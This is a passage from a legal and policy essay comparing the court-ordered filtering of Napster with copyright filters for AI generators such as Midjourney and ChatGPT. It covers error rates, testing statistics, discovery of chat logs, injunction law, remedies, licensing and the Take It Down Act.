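| 100 million outputs instead of 1 billion | 60 | 99,990 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 outputs infringes | 6,000 | 999,000 | 49.9% |
| Filter catches 99.94% | 60 | 999,900 | 9.1% |
| Filter wrongly blocks 0.01% | 600 | 99,990 | 49.9% |

The catch rate affects the number of missed items as much as the amount of infringement does, but it hardly affects the share of blocks that are correct. Even if a filter caught every infringing output, only 9.1% of its blocks would be correct if it still blocked 0.1% of the lawful ones. The provider can improve both rates, but lowering the wrongful-block rate does far more to make blocks accurate. As a rough guide, half the blocks are correct when the wrongful-block rate equals the share of outputs that infringe.

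A real provider usually cannot lower one error rate without raising the other, because a more sensitive filter blocks more lawful outputs as well as more infringing ones. Suppose it could eliminate the last 600 missed items by doubling the wrongful-block rate to 0.2%. It would then block another 999,900 lawful outputs a day, or about 1,670 for each additional infringing one it caught. Patel's standard would require the provider to make that change, while Wilson's would at least let it object that the change did not preserve lawful uses.

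The same filter would have suited Napster well. In Olkin's sample, about 87% of the files belonged to copyright holders. Suppose the owners had given notice of all those works and Napster had applied the filter to a million files with the same mix. It would have missed 5,220 infringing files and wrongly blocked only 130 lawful ones, so more than 99.9% of its blocks would have been correct. Napster's real filters wrongly blocked far more than that, but a judge dealing with a service full of infringing music had good reason to worry mainly about missed files. The same goes for an AI add-on made to draw a single protected character, where nearly every output may infringe.

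The base rate also makes Napster's 0.02% a poor target for AI providers. In the example, only 0.01% of the service's outputs would infringe even with the filter turned off, which is already below Napster's figure.

In some respects, the example makes AI filtering look easier than it is. The classifier that Koutsikos and colleagues tested on AI reworkings of songs caught far fewer than 99.4% of them, and the example leaves out disagreement about which outputs infringe. But many of the 999,900 wrongful blocks would be minor annoyances if the service could offer a different picture instead.

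### One copy and millions of people

Frackman argued for an error rate near zero because everyone who downloaded a missed song from Napster could offer it to others. If the number of people with a song doubled every day, one copy would become more than a million in 20 days. Missing a few copies could undo most of the benefit of blocking the rest. A California court made the same argument in a 2010 injunction, published by Justia, against a service whose users automatically passed each work on to "innumerable others" while downloading it.

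The argument is weaker for an AI output that only one user sees. If the filter misses a picture of Chewbacca, one subscriber gets it, and the next who wants one has to make a new request and get past the filter again. In the example, 600 missed items would mean roughly 600 people with an infringing output, rather than 600 sources from which millions could download it.

The number can still grow if the subscriber posts the picture or a gallery on the service shows it to everyone. It can also grow if someone finds a description that reliably gets Chewbacca past the filter without naming him, because thousands of others can copy it, much as Napster's users learned the misspellings that its filters missed. The filter's mistakes would then be repeated rather than random, and an average catch rate of 99.4% would be a poor measure of how easily a determined user could get the character.

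What the output can replace also matters. A perfect copy of a song or book can replace a purchase even if the user never shares it. A new picture of Chewbacca does not replace a *Star Wars* film, though it might replace a licensed poster. Even if nobody shares anything, 600 missed items a day add up to 219,000 a year, which a copyright owner could reasonably refuse to ignore.

The case for allowing almost no missed items is therefore strongest for verbatim copies and for anything the service publishes, where filters also work best. For private pictures and loose resemblances, each missed item usually does less harm and filters are less accurate, so insisting on zero misses would block many lawful outputs for comparatively little protection. The people who lose those outputs would generally have no lawyer in court. In 2001 Napster at least had a commercial reason to argue for its users, but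 an AI provider fined for missed items and not for wrongful blocks would have a strong incentive to block too much.

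## Testing whether the provider complies

Patel could not hold Napster to any error rate without knowing how many songs were getting past its filter, and the two sides gave her very different figures. AI companies and copyright owners are now having similar arguments.

### Reports, hearings and a neutral adviser

Napster filed its first three compliance reports on March 12, March 20 and April 3, 2001. In them, it described its filters, complained about faulty notices, and admitted that some misspelled names would get through. Most of its figures measured how much work it had done, such as the roughly 26,000 pairs of artists and titles it had entered into its filter by the first report. That count didn't show how many songs users could still find. The record companies replied on March 27 with their own report, accusing Napster of "almost willful disobedience", as Computerworld reported.

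At a hearing in April, Patel told Napster, "You created this monster, you figure it out", according to Out-Law, a legal news service. But she also appointed A.J. Nichols, an electrical engineer, as a neutral expert on the technical questions. Nichols had done the same job in a dispute between Sun and Microsoft over the Java programming language. According to IEEE's *Operating in Neutral*, he explained technology to the judge and carried out tasks for her, such as examining whether Napster was doing everything it could to block the songs.

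Napster's chief executive, Hank Barry, had wanted an independent arbiter to settle technical questions. But Out-Law reported that Napster later complained to the Ninth Circuit that Nichols had set timetables and "effectively put himself in control" of developing its new filter. Napster objected to how much Patel had relied on Nichols, not to his appointment. Beezer explained that the Ninth Circuit approved Nichols's role because he had never made findings of fact or law on his own.

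That answers the complaint that Patel had handed over her job, but not the complaint about the engineering. An adviser who helps design a filter may later have to judge his own work. A court that appointed someone like Nichols to examine an AI company would do better to have one expert test the filter and leave its design to the company.

### The rival tests of spring 2001

On March 27, Hilary Rosen of the RIAA said that "virtually all" the music Napster claimed to have filtered out was still available. Barry answered that the number of files on the index had fallen by 57%, from 370 million to 160 million, according to CNNfn's *Napster not complying* (2001). Both could have been right, because Rosen was counting songs and Barry was counting files, and a song stayed available as long as one copy was left.

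Barry's figures show that the fall came from users sharing fewer files, not from users leaving. The average user was sharing 74 files, down from 198, so the totals imply that the number of connected users had risen from about 1.9 million to 2.2 million. Internet News' *Napster Use Plummets* (2001) reported that Webnoize had measured a similar drop, from 172 songs per user to 71. Neither count shows whether Napster removed the right files.

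The companies' success rate in searches for exact artists and titles fell from over 70% to zero once Napster began to block those searches. The zero is weak evidence that Napster complied, because exact searches miss misspelled copies. Suppose Napster has notice of 100 songs, each with 45 correctly named copies and 5 misspelled ones. If it removes all the correctly named copies and blocks searches for the exact names, those searches will find nothing, but 500 misspelled copies will remain.

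| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Copies removed | 4,500 of 5,000, or 90% |
| Songs that an exact search finds | 0 of 100 |
| Songs with at least one copy still on the index | 100 of 100 |

Napster could truthfully report the first two results and the record companies the third.

The companies had also searched for misspellings and for 75 unreleased works, and said they could find nearly all of them. Most of these searches returned nothing when Napster repeated them, but by then it had blocked the misspellings in the companies' report. Repeating the searches therefore couldn't show whether its filter would catch misspellings nobody had reported. A fairer test would have used new misspellings.

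The companies' method could also make the filter look worse than it was. Napster pointed out that their search for the song title "Abracadabra" had returned 20 file names that included different works by at least six artists. Someone therefore had to listen to the files before counting them as failures.

### Why a generator is harder to test

Napster and the record companies could at least search the same index at the same time. With a generator, the result depends on what the testers type. The lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other news publishers against OpenAI shows how much difference this makes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gave the results of several searches for the publishers' articles:

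| Test | Size | Copying found |
|---|---|---|
| Search of real ChatGPT conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim copies |
| Prompts about randomly chosen works | 710 works, over 68,000 outputs | None |
| OpenAI's attempts to force copying | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text, on average |
| Publishers' attempts to force copying | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

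These are OpenAI's figures, and it selected them to support its case. The publishers' experts also used models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot access. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that, as of November, the judge had not yet taken up the two sides' motions.

The search of real conversations estimates how often ordinary users receive copied text, which a court needs to know to assess the harm. It is a poor measure of how well a filter works. OpenAI argues that people do not use ChatGPT to get old news articles, and if that is true, the search would find few copies even without a filter.

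The attempts to force copying show what a determined person could get, which matters if a court wants to know whether safeguards can withstand an attack or whether the model still contains a work, as in the Munich cases. They do not show that any customer has done the same. But such tricks can spread, so a provider should run both kinds of test and report them separately. A complaint procedure like Anthropic's can reveal individual failures but not the failure rate, because nobody counts the requests that the safeguards handled correctly.

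Repeating a prompt can also change the result. If each of GEMA's 176 attempts to get one song out of Suno had a 1 in 176 chance of success, a tester who stopped after ten would have had about a 6% chance of finding the song. A tester who ran each prompt once could easily have reported that Suno was safe.

The provider may replace the model or adjust its filters between tests. Napster also changed its filters, which is partly why the rival results from March and April differed. AI testers need to record the exact version they used, and a court can't assume that a good result for one version still holds for the next.

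### How many tests are enough

Tests can find no failures even when the failure rate is above zero. Suppose a service produces an infringing output once in every 1,000 requests. A single random test has a 0.999 chance of finding nothing, so the chance that 3,000 independent tests all find nothing is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. A clean result from 3,000 tests therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

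Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*. To rule out a rate above 1 in a million, testers need about 3 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, they need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no other failures.

Under the rule, OpenAI's 68,000 clean outputs exclude a copying rate above roughly 44 per million. But the search of real conversations found only 1.2 copies per million, and at that rate a test of 68,000 outputs would find no copies about 92% of the time. OpenAI's prompts were at least about the publishers' works, so they should have been more likely to produce copies than a typical conversation.

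The outputs were not fully independent either, since OpenAI's expert obtained an average of about 96 for each of the 710 works. For estimating how many of the publishers' works ChatGPT might repeat, the effective sample size is closer to 710 than to 68,000. Even if ChatGPT repeated none of those 710 works, it might still repeat as many as about 1 in 240 of the publishers' works.

The 20 million conversations are much more informative. A count of 24 in 20 million is 1.2 per million. Allowing for chance, the true rate would probably be between 0.8 and 1.8 per million, if the sample was random and the search found every copy. At 1.2 per million, a service with a billion conversations a day would deliver about 1,200 verbatim copies a day.

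Testers also have to recognise the failures. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 3 million outputs would need about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. Software is faster but misses some failures. If testers relied on a detector that caught 56.5% of copies, like Koutsikos and colleagues' classifier for AI reworkings of songs, 3,000 clean results would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 565, instead of 1 in 1,000.

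### The OpenAI conversation logs

The publishers first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, then accepted a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that proposal, and Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

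OpenAI (2025) had objected that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or between 200 and 1,200, were likely to be relevant. But to calculate a rate, the publishers needed the total number of conversations that the copies came from. They also needed to read some of the supposedly irrelevant conversations to check whether OpenAI's search had missed anything.

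Even the full sample may not be representative. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of replacing about 10% of the conversations they had selected, half of them because it had deleted the originals. The replacements probably had little effect on the count of verbatim copies. Even if the million deleted conversations had contained copies at ten times the average rate, the total would have risen only from 24 to about 35.

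The publishers' complaint about earlier deletions is more serious. They say OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations, including ones where the user had turned off chat history, and that nobody can now tell whether those contained more copying. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes the order, which covers one set of 78 million and another of 10 million. The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

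These logs provide a second denominator, and both sides should keep it separate from any count made after the filter. Suppose the 88 million contained 880 copies, or 10 per million, and a set of 20 million from after the filter contained 20, or 1 per million. The filter would seem to have stopped about 90% of the copying. Combining the two sets would give 8.3 per million, which is not the rate for either period.

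The real comparison would be less tidy, because the 20 million sample may itself include conversations from before the filter. The publishers had asked for conversations going back to December 2022. The publishers also say that the 88 million logs include no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. If so, the logs can be used to study what the model had memorised, but not how often it copied an article it had just looked up.

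Gathering this evidence intrudes on the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. Users tell chatbots about their health, work and families. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. Stein thought the users' privacy interests were limited because they had voluntarily given the conversations to OpenAI, though few users are likely to have expected a newspaper's experts to read them.

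Removing personal details can also remove the evidence. OpenAI first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer redactions, but the publishers complained that it still hid some of their names and web addresses.

A neutral expert could reduce the conflict by searching the logs on the company's premises. The expert would report the total number of conversations and give the copyright owner only the matches and a small random sample of the other conversations, to check whether the search missed any. The company would still have to keep logs for a while, but not all of them. A truly random sample of a few million conversations would be enough to detect matches that occur at a rate of one in a million.

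### The studios' unused prompts

In Disney and Universal's case against Midjourney, the parties disputed how much the studios had to disclose about their own tests. The studios agreed to disclose the prompts behind the images in their complaint and the other images Midjourney had generated at the same time. Midjourney also wanted the rest of the studios' prompts, which presumably included failed attempts to produce the characters.

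In June 2026, a federal court in California refused to make the studios disclose their unused prompts to Midjourney. The law professor Tushnet (2026) explains in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that the court treated these prompts as work product, material that a party prepares for a lawsuit and can usually keep confidential. Midjourney argued that the studios had given up this protection by typing the prompts into a service whose terms make prompts public by default. The court disagreed, but noted that Midjourney could look for the studios' prompts in its own records.

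The ruling leaves unknown how many attempts the studios needed to get their examples. If a complaint shows 40 pictures of famous characters, the studios may have needed 40 attempts or 4,000. The pictures prove that Midjourney can produce the characters but not how easily. Tushnet worries that not knowing the number makes it harder for a provider to show that its safeguards usually work, which could matter to a fair use defence. She suggests that if a provider offered evidence of its safeguards, the studios might then have to show that the safeguards failed.

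The court thought the missing prompts would hardly affect any damages, since subscribers had entered tens of millions of prompts related to the studios' works and the parties were finalising a plan to sample them. A sample should be better evidence than examples selected by either side. Infringing results may be common because the prompts all concern the studios' works. A random sample of 10,000 would estimate their share to within about one percentage point.

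But the denominator depends on how the parties choose the prompts. If they search for characters' names, they will miss subscribers who got C-3PO by asking for "a famous film robot". The share of requests for C-3PO that produce him will also be far higher than the share of all Midjourney's pictures that show him. Napster's 99.4% and 0.02% differed for a similar reason.

The ruling concerns lawyers preparing a complaint, but a judge supervising a filter could still require both sides to agree on a test beforehand and record every attempt.

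### What a compliance report should contain

A provider could prevent many of these disputes by including the following in each report:

- the model version, filter settings and date of every test, with any changes since the last report
- the works it has been told to block, and any notices it rejected, with reasons
- the total number of outputs it sampled from, how it chose the sample, and anything it deleted or replaced
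- separate results for ordinary use and for deliberate attempts to defeat the filter, including failed attempts and the number of times testers ran each prompt
- the actual counts behind every percentage, and the highest failure rate that the results still allow
- how testers decided that an output was a copy, and how many known copies their method missed
- the number of wrongful blocks, estimated by having people check a random sample of blocked outputs
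- results for prompts that the provider had not seen before the test
- the provider's own internal tests, including unfavorable ones
- who checked the results, which logs they saw, and when the provider will delete those logs.

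## Deciding what follows when the provider cannot comply

When Judge Patel told Napster in July 2001 to keep its file transfers off, the company expected to be closed for weeks. Harris quotes its chief executive, Hank Barry, promising to go "full steam ahead" with a paid service later that summer. But the free service never came back, and the original company went bankrupt before it could open the paid one to the public, so an order to filter ended in permanent closure. A court that finds an AI provider's filter inadequate will have to decide whether to risk the same result, and it has several milder remedies to consider first.

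### From shutdown to bankruptcy

Napster tried to settle the lawsuits against it. Metallica and Dr. Dre settled in July 2001, and Stereophile reports that Napster was to block their songs until it had "an acceptable business model". In September it agreed to pay songwriters and music publishers $26 million for past use, plus a $10 million advance on future royalties. It already had licences from two smaller record companies, Edel in Germany and TVT in the United States. But it never settled with the major record companies, which were about to launch their own subscription services.

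The German media group Bertelsmann kept Napster operating with $85 million. In May 2002 it offered another $8 million for the company's assets, and Napster filed for bankruptcy protection as part of the deal. Hits Daily Double's *Napster Turns to Chapter 11* puts Napster's assets at less than $10 million and its debts at more than $100 million. The record companies opposed the sale and complained that Bertelsmann was reluctant to hand over documents about its loans to Napster, according to Deseret News' *Bankruptcy judge blocks sale of Napster to investor*. In September a bankruptcy judge blocked the sale because Napster's top executive had conflicting loyalties, as CBS News' *Napster Sale Blocked* reports.

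Roxio, which made CD-burning software, then bought what was left of Napster for $5.3 million in cash, according to CDRinfo's *Roxio snaps up Napster* (2002). Pinsent Masons' *Napster’s takeover by Roxio approved* explains that Roxio got the assets without the lawsuits.

Nobody can tell from Napster's bankruptcy whether the company would have survived with an effective filter. Patel's demand for zero errors led to a shutdown that drove away Napster's audience just as it was preparing to charge for music. But Napster had earned almost nothing before the shutdown, and the record companies' claims for past infringement would have continued even if its filter had been perfect.

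### Where the users went

As many as 150,000 people were still logging on to Napster after the July hearing, although they could not download anything. That was less than a tenth of the number connected at once in March.

Other file-sharing networks were ready for Napster's users. The research firm Webnoize estimated that people downloaded about 3 billion files from four of Napster's rivals in August 2001, slightly more than the 2.8 billion they had downloaded from Napster in February. StreamCast, which distributed Morpheus, had courted these users. Wilson found in 2006 that its executives had discussed the possibility that a court would make Napster filter, and that it had run an online advertisement asking, "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?"

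The Webnoize estimates show that file sharing as a whole survived Napster's closure. They count files, not people, so they can't show how many of Napster's users moved and how many gave up. Internet use was also growing quickly, and people might have downloaded even more if Napster had stayed open.

The effect on music sales is harder to measure. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, compared downloads with album sales in the United States in late 2002. Popular albums sell well and attract many downloads, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore looked at German school holidays, when teenagers there were at home sharing more files. This made downloading easier for Americans without directly affecting American sales. They found no statistically detectable effect of downloads on sales. Seung-Hyun Hong (2013), in *Measuring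 the Effect of Napster on Recorded Music Sales*, compared households with and without internet access and attributed about 20% of the fall in sales during the Napster period to file sharing, mainly in households with children aged 6 to 17.

The two studies cover different periods and address different questions, so both could be right. Neither measured what the shutdown achieved. That would require comparison with a period without file sharing, and there was hardly any such period because the replacements were already running when Napster closed.

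StreamCast later showed the court an article that also found no detectable effect on sales. Wilson replied that it would make no difference even if file sharing increased sales, because owners may decide how to distribute their work whether or not the decision makes business sense. That is a good answer to whether the owners have suffered a legal wrong, but it is less helpful to a judge choosing between remedies, who would want to know how much a shutdown would protect the owners.

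### The test for an injunction since 2006

In 2001 the Ninth Circuit presumed irreparable harm if a copyright owner showed it would probably win. The Supreme Court undermined that presumption five years later in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case.

A jury had found that eBay infringed MercExchange's patent on a kind of online marketplace. The trial judge nevertheless refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license the patent. The appeals court reversed the decision, since its general rule was to grant an injunction whenever a valid patent had been infringed. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both approaches. Under the opinion, which WIPO publishes, anyone who wants a permanent injunction must show that:

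- they have suffered an injury that cannot be repaired
- money would not compensate them adequately
- the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction
- the injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Court added that it had always refused to make injunctions automatic in copyright cases too. In *Grokster*, Wilson concluded that the record companies and studios now had to prove irreparable harm. The Ninth Circuit later took the same view, including for preliminary injunctions like Napster's.

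Napster would probably have lost under the new test as well, because Wilson's two reasons for finding irreparable harm in StreamCast's case also applied to Napster. StreamCast could never have paid for all the infringement it had encouraged, and every downloaded copy could spread beyond Morpheus, where the owners would have had to pursue each new infringer separately.

They are less true of a successful AI service. In their complaint, Disney and Universal put Midjourney's 2024 revenue at $300 million. The law allows up to $150,000 in damages for each work that a company wilfully infringes, however many copies it makes. If the studios won the maximum for 200 works, Midjourney would owe $30 million, only a tenth of that revenue. Also, a picture that one subscriber generates privately does not spread the way songs did on Morpheus.

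The studios rely mainly on a different kind of harm, the loss of control. They say Midjourney undercuts companies that pay to use the characters and accept restrictions on their use. Midjourney could answer that a character available for licensing has a price, so money is an adequate remedy. Since *eBay*, that argument can help a defendant but doesn't automatically defeat an injunction, because the Supreme Court said that some owners who prefer to license may still deserve one.

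The justices disagreed about how often money would be enough. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by two others, pointed out that courts had traditionally granted injunctions in most patent cases because it is hard to protect a right to exclude people by making them pay afterward. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by three others, worried about owners of a patent on one small component who threaten to stop the whole product so they can charge an exorbitant fee.

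Kennedy's worry applies quite well to a general image generator, because any one studio's characters are a small part of what it can draw. An order to stop drawing those characters gives the studio no unfair advantage, but an order closing the service until it stops drawing them gives the studio power over everything else the service does. Wilson set the worry aside in StreamCast's case because infringement was the company's whole business.

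A court can still order a shutdown. In *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al*, a federal court in New York applied the *eBay* test and in 2010 granted a permanent injunction against the maker of LimeWire, another file-sharing program. The injunction required the company to disable searching, downloading and uploading, which left very little of the program.

### Choosing a remedy

Suppose an image service has received notices for 1,000 characters and reliably blocks 950 of them. The other 50, most of them obscure, still appear in about 100 of the million pictures it generates each day.

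A judge could give the service more time. That makes sense if a solution is on its way, for example if the studios have just sent reference pictures or a new model is due in three months. In *Grokster*, the film studios similarly proposed reviewing the filter for videos after 180 days because the technology was improving quickly. But a company that is making money has little reason to hurry. Harris wrote that Napster had been "buying time" until its paid service was ready. A judge can reduce that risk by setting a deadline and requiring a crude measure in the meantime, such as refusing any prompt that names one of the 50 characters.

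Fines make delay expensive. At $1,000 a picture, 100 pictures a day would cost the service $36.5 million a year, so it would have good reason to spend $10 million on a better filter. The Munich court has threatened OpenAI with fines for each violation. American judges can impose fines for civil contempt, either to force a party to obey or to compensate the other side, but a party that proves it cannot obey has a defence. Fines are therefore useful against a provider that could do better and has chosen not to, but much less useful if no existing filter can block the 50 characters.

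A court can also order a redesign, as Patel did when she made Napster use fingerprints. Wilson planned to order one for Morpheus after a special master, an independent expert, recommended the most effective filter. Our image service might have to compare every output with reference pictures, or leave the 50 characters out of its next model. A redesign deals with the cause of the problem, but it also involves the court in engineering decisions for years. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, observed that choosing a special master and waiting for advice would add more legal process. StreamCast went bankrupt in 2008, so Wilson's approach was never fully tested.

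Often it would be quicker to suspend the part of the service that causes most of the infringement. Officially, Patel had only suspended downloading on Napster. People could still log on, but they came only to download, so the order closed the service in practice. An image service has more separable parts. If 80 of the 100 infringing pictures each day come from subscribers who upload film stills, the judge can suspend uploads without affecting other users. A public gallery is even easier to do without. This remedy fails if the pictures come from ordinary text prompts, since making pictures from those prompts is the main product.

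Closing the whole service is the only remedy that works no matter how bad the filter is. It is reasonable for a service like Napster, where users shared most of the music without permission. Closing our image service would stop 999,900 other pictures a day to prevent 100.

The judge could instead let the service continue and make it pay for the infringing pictures it fails to block. This seems fair if the provider has tried everything feasible and the owners would have licensed the characters anyway. Someone would also have to count the infringing pictures, which a sampling plan like the one in the Midjourney case would make easier. But owners would have to license their characters whether they want to or not, which is why the Ninth Circuit refused to let Napster pay a royalty in 2001. A studio that never wants its children's character in a violent scene will not regard payment as equivalent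 to blocking the picture.

A judge can use more than one of these remedies. Wilson began with a filter and warned that if StreamCast disobeyed, he could stop it from selling advertising on old versions of Morpheus or shut it down. For the image service with 50 troublesome characters, a sensible order would probably combine a deadline for better filtering with damages for what still gets through. Closing the service would make sense if the provider ignored the order, but not merely because the last few characters were hard to filter.

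### Whether inability is an excuse

Many people would find that too generous. A restaurant that cannot keep rats out of its kitchen has to close, even if most of its meals are safe, and nobody objects that the inspector has demanded the impossible. Midjourney chose to sell pictures before it knew how to keep other people's characters out of them, and it seems unfair to make the studios, which had no say in that choice, put up with the failures. Wilson quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit decision for the point that an infringer "cannot complain of the harm that will befall it" when a court properly makes it stop.

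Excusing a company from an order because its product is impossible to filter would also give its competitors a reason to build such products. Wilson wrote in a footnote that a future defendant might build one intentionally, and that a complete ban might then be the only effective remedy, but he did not decide whether a court could impose one.

However, a studio's copyright in its characters does not give it control over every machine that can draw them. For that reason, Wilson refused to require a perfect filter before Morpheus could be distributed.

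Napster also closed before it had a trial. In 2000 Patel considered whether an injunction would ruin the company, but she gave this little weight because there was so much infringement. The service had no working filter then. If the new filter worked as well as Napster claimed, the service she kept closed in July 2001 had much less infringement and possibly a stronger case for its lawful uses. Under *eBay*, a judge would have to compare the hardships as they stood after the filtering.

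The restaurant comparison is weaker than it looks, because an inspector does not usually close a restaurant over one dish that the kitchen could take off the menu. The decision should depend on how much of the business relies on infringement. StreamCast had built its business on infringement, so its complaint about the cost of filtering deserved little sympathy. A provider that mostly generates lawful pictures, and has used the best filter it can get, has a much better claim to stay open.

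### What the studios want from Midjourney

Disney and Universal have asked the court to bar Midjourney from offering its image and video services "without appropriate copyright protection measures". Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, reports that their lead lawyer, David Singer, has said they do not want to close Midjourney's business, only to stop it copying their films and programs. The request is consistent with Singer's statement if "appropriate" means a good filter. If it means a filter that lets no infringing pictures through, the studios are asking for what Patel imposed on Napster.

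Midjourney says it cannot police its tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to notify it of infringement, according to Bloomberg Government. That might persuade a judge not to require a perfect filter, but it is a poor reason to have no copyright filter.

The studios may have to help define "appropriate". Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* notes that the court has let Midjourney obtain limited evidence from them about technological safeguards and the scope of the relief they want. If the studios use AI image tools with imperfect filters for their own productions, they will find it harder to insist that Midjourney's be perfect.

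A finding about Midjourney's advertising would matter here too. In August 2026 the studios told the court that *Cox* still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. StreamCast argued that it could distribute Morpheus without a filter once it stopped encouraging infringement. Wilson disagreed, because the earlier promotion had attracted the customers who were still using Morpheus. If the studios prove that Midjourney used their characters to attract subscribers, Midjourney could not avoid a filtering order just by changing its advertisements.

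A decision on remedies is probably a long way off. On September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge was still approving the procedure for Midjourney to hand over its training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

### Licences

The parties may agree on a licence before a court decides. A licence makes some of the copying lawful, so the filter no longer has to block it. Napster wanted a licence from the major record companies but could not get terms that would have saved its free service. Hilary Rosen of the RIAA, the record companies' trade association, complained in July 2001 that legitimate services could hardly "compete with free", and the association's members had no obvious reason to help a competitor.

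Record companies have been quicker to make deals with AI music services. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025, and the two agreed to launch a licensed service in 2026. Until then, Udio was to keep its users' songs inside its platform and add fingerprinting and filtering. A month later Warner Music settled with Suno, which agreed to replace its models with licensed ones in 2026. Suno also agreed to block song downloads for free users and limit monthly downloads for paying users.

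These terms make filtering easier, and no court could easily have ordered them. If the filter misses a song, Udio can still find and delete it because it stays on Udio's platform, and it cannot compete with the original on Spotify. The services still need filters to recognise music whose owners have not agreed to a deal. Warner's licence did not protect Suno from GEMA, which won its case in Munich eight months later on behalf of songwriters and publishers.

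A licence negotiated under the threat of closure may also cost more than the music is worth, as Kennedy feared with patents. In February 2002 Patel allowed Napster to investigate whether the record companies had misused their copyrights, partly because their joint venture, MusicNet, had offered it music on restrictive terms. Large AI companies can probably afford to overpay, but a small one might have to close. A songwriter without a large publisher may never receive an offer.

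### Models that nobody can recall

Wilson kept Morpheus open partly because its users could have gone on sharing files without StreamCast. The company could not force people with old, unfiltered versions to upgrade, but it could nag them with messages. A witness for iMesh, a rival that had done this, thought only hundreds or thousands of its customers still had the old software.

The developer of an open-weight image model cannot even do that. Once someone has downloaded the model, it works without an internet connection for as long as they keep it. If a court closed Midjourney, a subscriber who wanted pictures of Chewbacca could download such a model and an add-on for the character, and would face no filter. The studios might therefore be better off with a filtered Midjourney than with none.

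That argument has limits. Running an image model at home takes a good graphics card and some patience, whereas Napster's successors were free and about as easy to use as Napster. Many of Midjourney's customers would probably move to another commercial service, which would benefit the studios if its filter was better. The experience of 2001 shows that people will switch to a convenient substitute, but we can't use it to estimate reliably how many would choose an unfiltered model over a filtered service.

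Courts can also make the substitutes less convenient. They can order sites to delete the character add-ons they host, as the Hangzhou court did with Ultraman, although they cannot retrieve models that people have already downloaded. Someone with only the general model could still draw Chewbacca, but would have much more trouble with a character that rarely appeared in its training data.

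## Imposing a narrower duty that can be met

A court or legislature can avoid many of these problems by requiring less. It can require a provider to remove reported material, maintain reasonable safeguards, refuse to generate one kind of image, or label its model's output. None of these duties requires the provider to recognise every infringement. Lawmakers and judges designed some of them for sexual images rather than copyright, but they are useful examples because companies already have to comply with them.

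### Removing reported images and exact copies

The Take It Down Act, a US law enacted in May 2025, prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent. It covers real photographs and realistic fakes, including those made with AI. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a procedure for removing such images.

The victim sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and helps the platform find it. According to the National Law Review, the request must also include contact details and a brief statement that the victim believes in good faith the image is nonconsensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

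The victim therefore does nearly all the work of identifying the image. Napster received a song's title and one file name and had to find every other copy, whereas a platform under this Act is told where to find the image it must delete. The platform doesn't have to work out who is in the picture or whether they consented.

Finding identical copies is also fairly easy, because their hashes match. But the Act doesn't define "identical", so it is unclear whether a platform must also use fingerprints to catch cropped or compressed copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear too.

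The Act does little to prevent wrongful removals. It protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the image no formal way to object. A platform with 48 hours to decide has a strong reason to delete an image before checking whether the request is valid. A similar rule for copyright would let a company get a rival's pictures removed just by claiming to own the copyright.

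The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platforms' duties. Orrick reports that the FTC wrote to at least 15 large companies on May 11 to remind them of the deadline. On May 19 the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no removal procedure. It then warned 12 "nudify" websites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the FTC accused the sites of having no way to request removal. In its template for the letters, the FTC threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation but made no formal finding that anyone had broken the law.

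A missing removal procedure is easy to prove, because FTC staff only have to visit the site. Late removals are harder to detect. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, the agency asks victims to report platforms that have not acted within 48 hours. Complaints alone don't show what share of requests platforms handle on time. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has advised platforms to give every request an identifying number, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. If platforms also recorded when each request arrived and when they removed the image, the FTC could calculate the share handled on time.

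The Act only partly fits AI services. It applies mainly to sites and apps that provide a forum for material from users, which could include a generator's public gallery. A service that delivers pictures privately to each subscriber is harder to call a forum, and nobody can report a picture that only one subscriber has seen.

### Safeguards and a complaints contact

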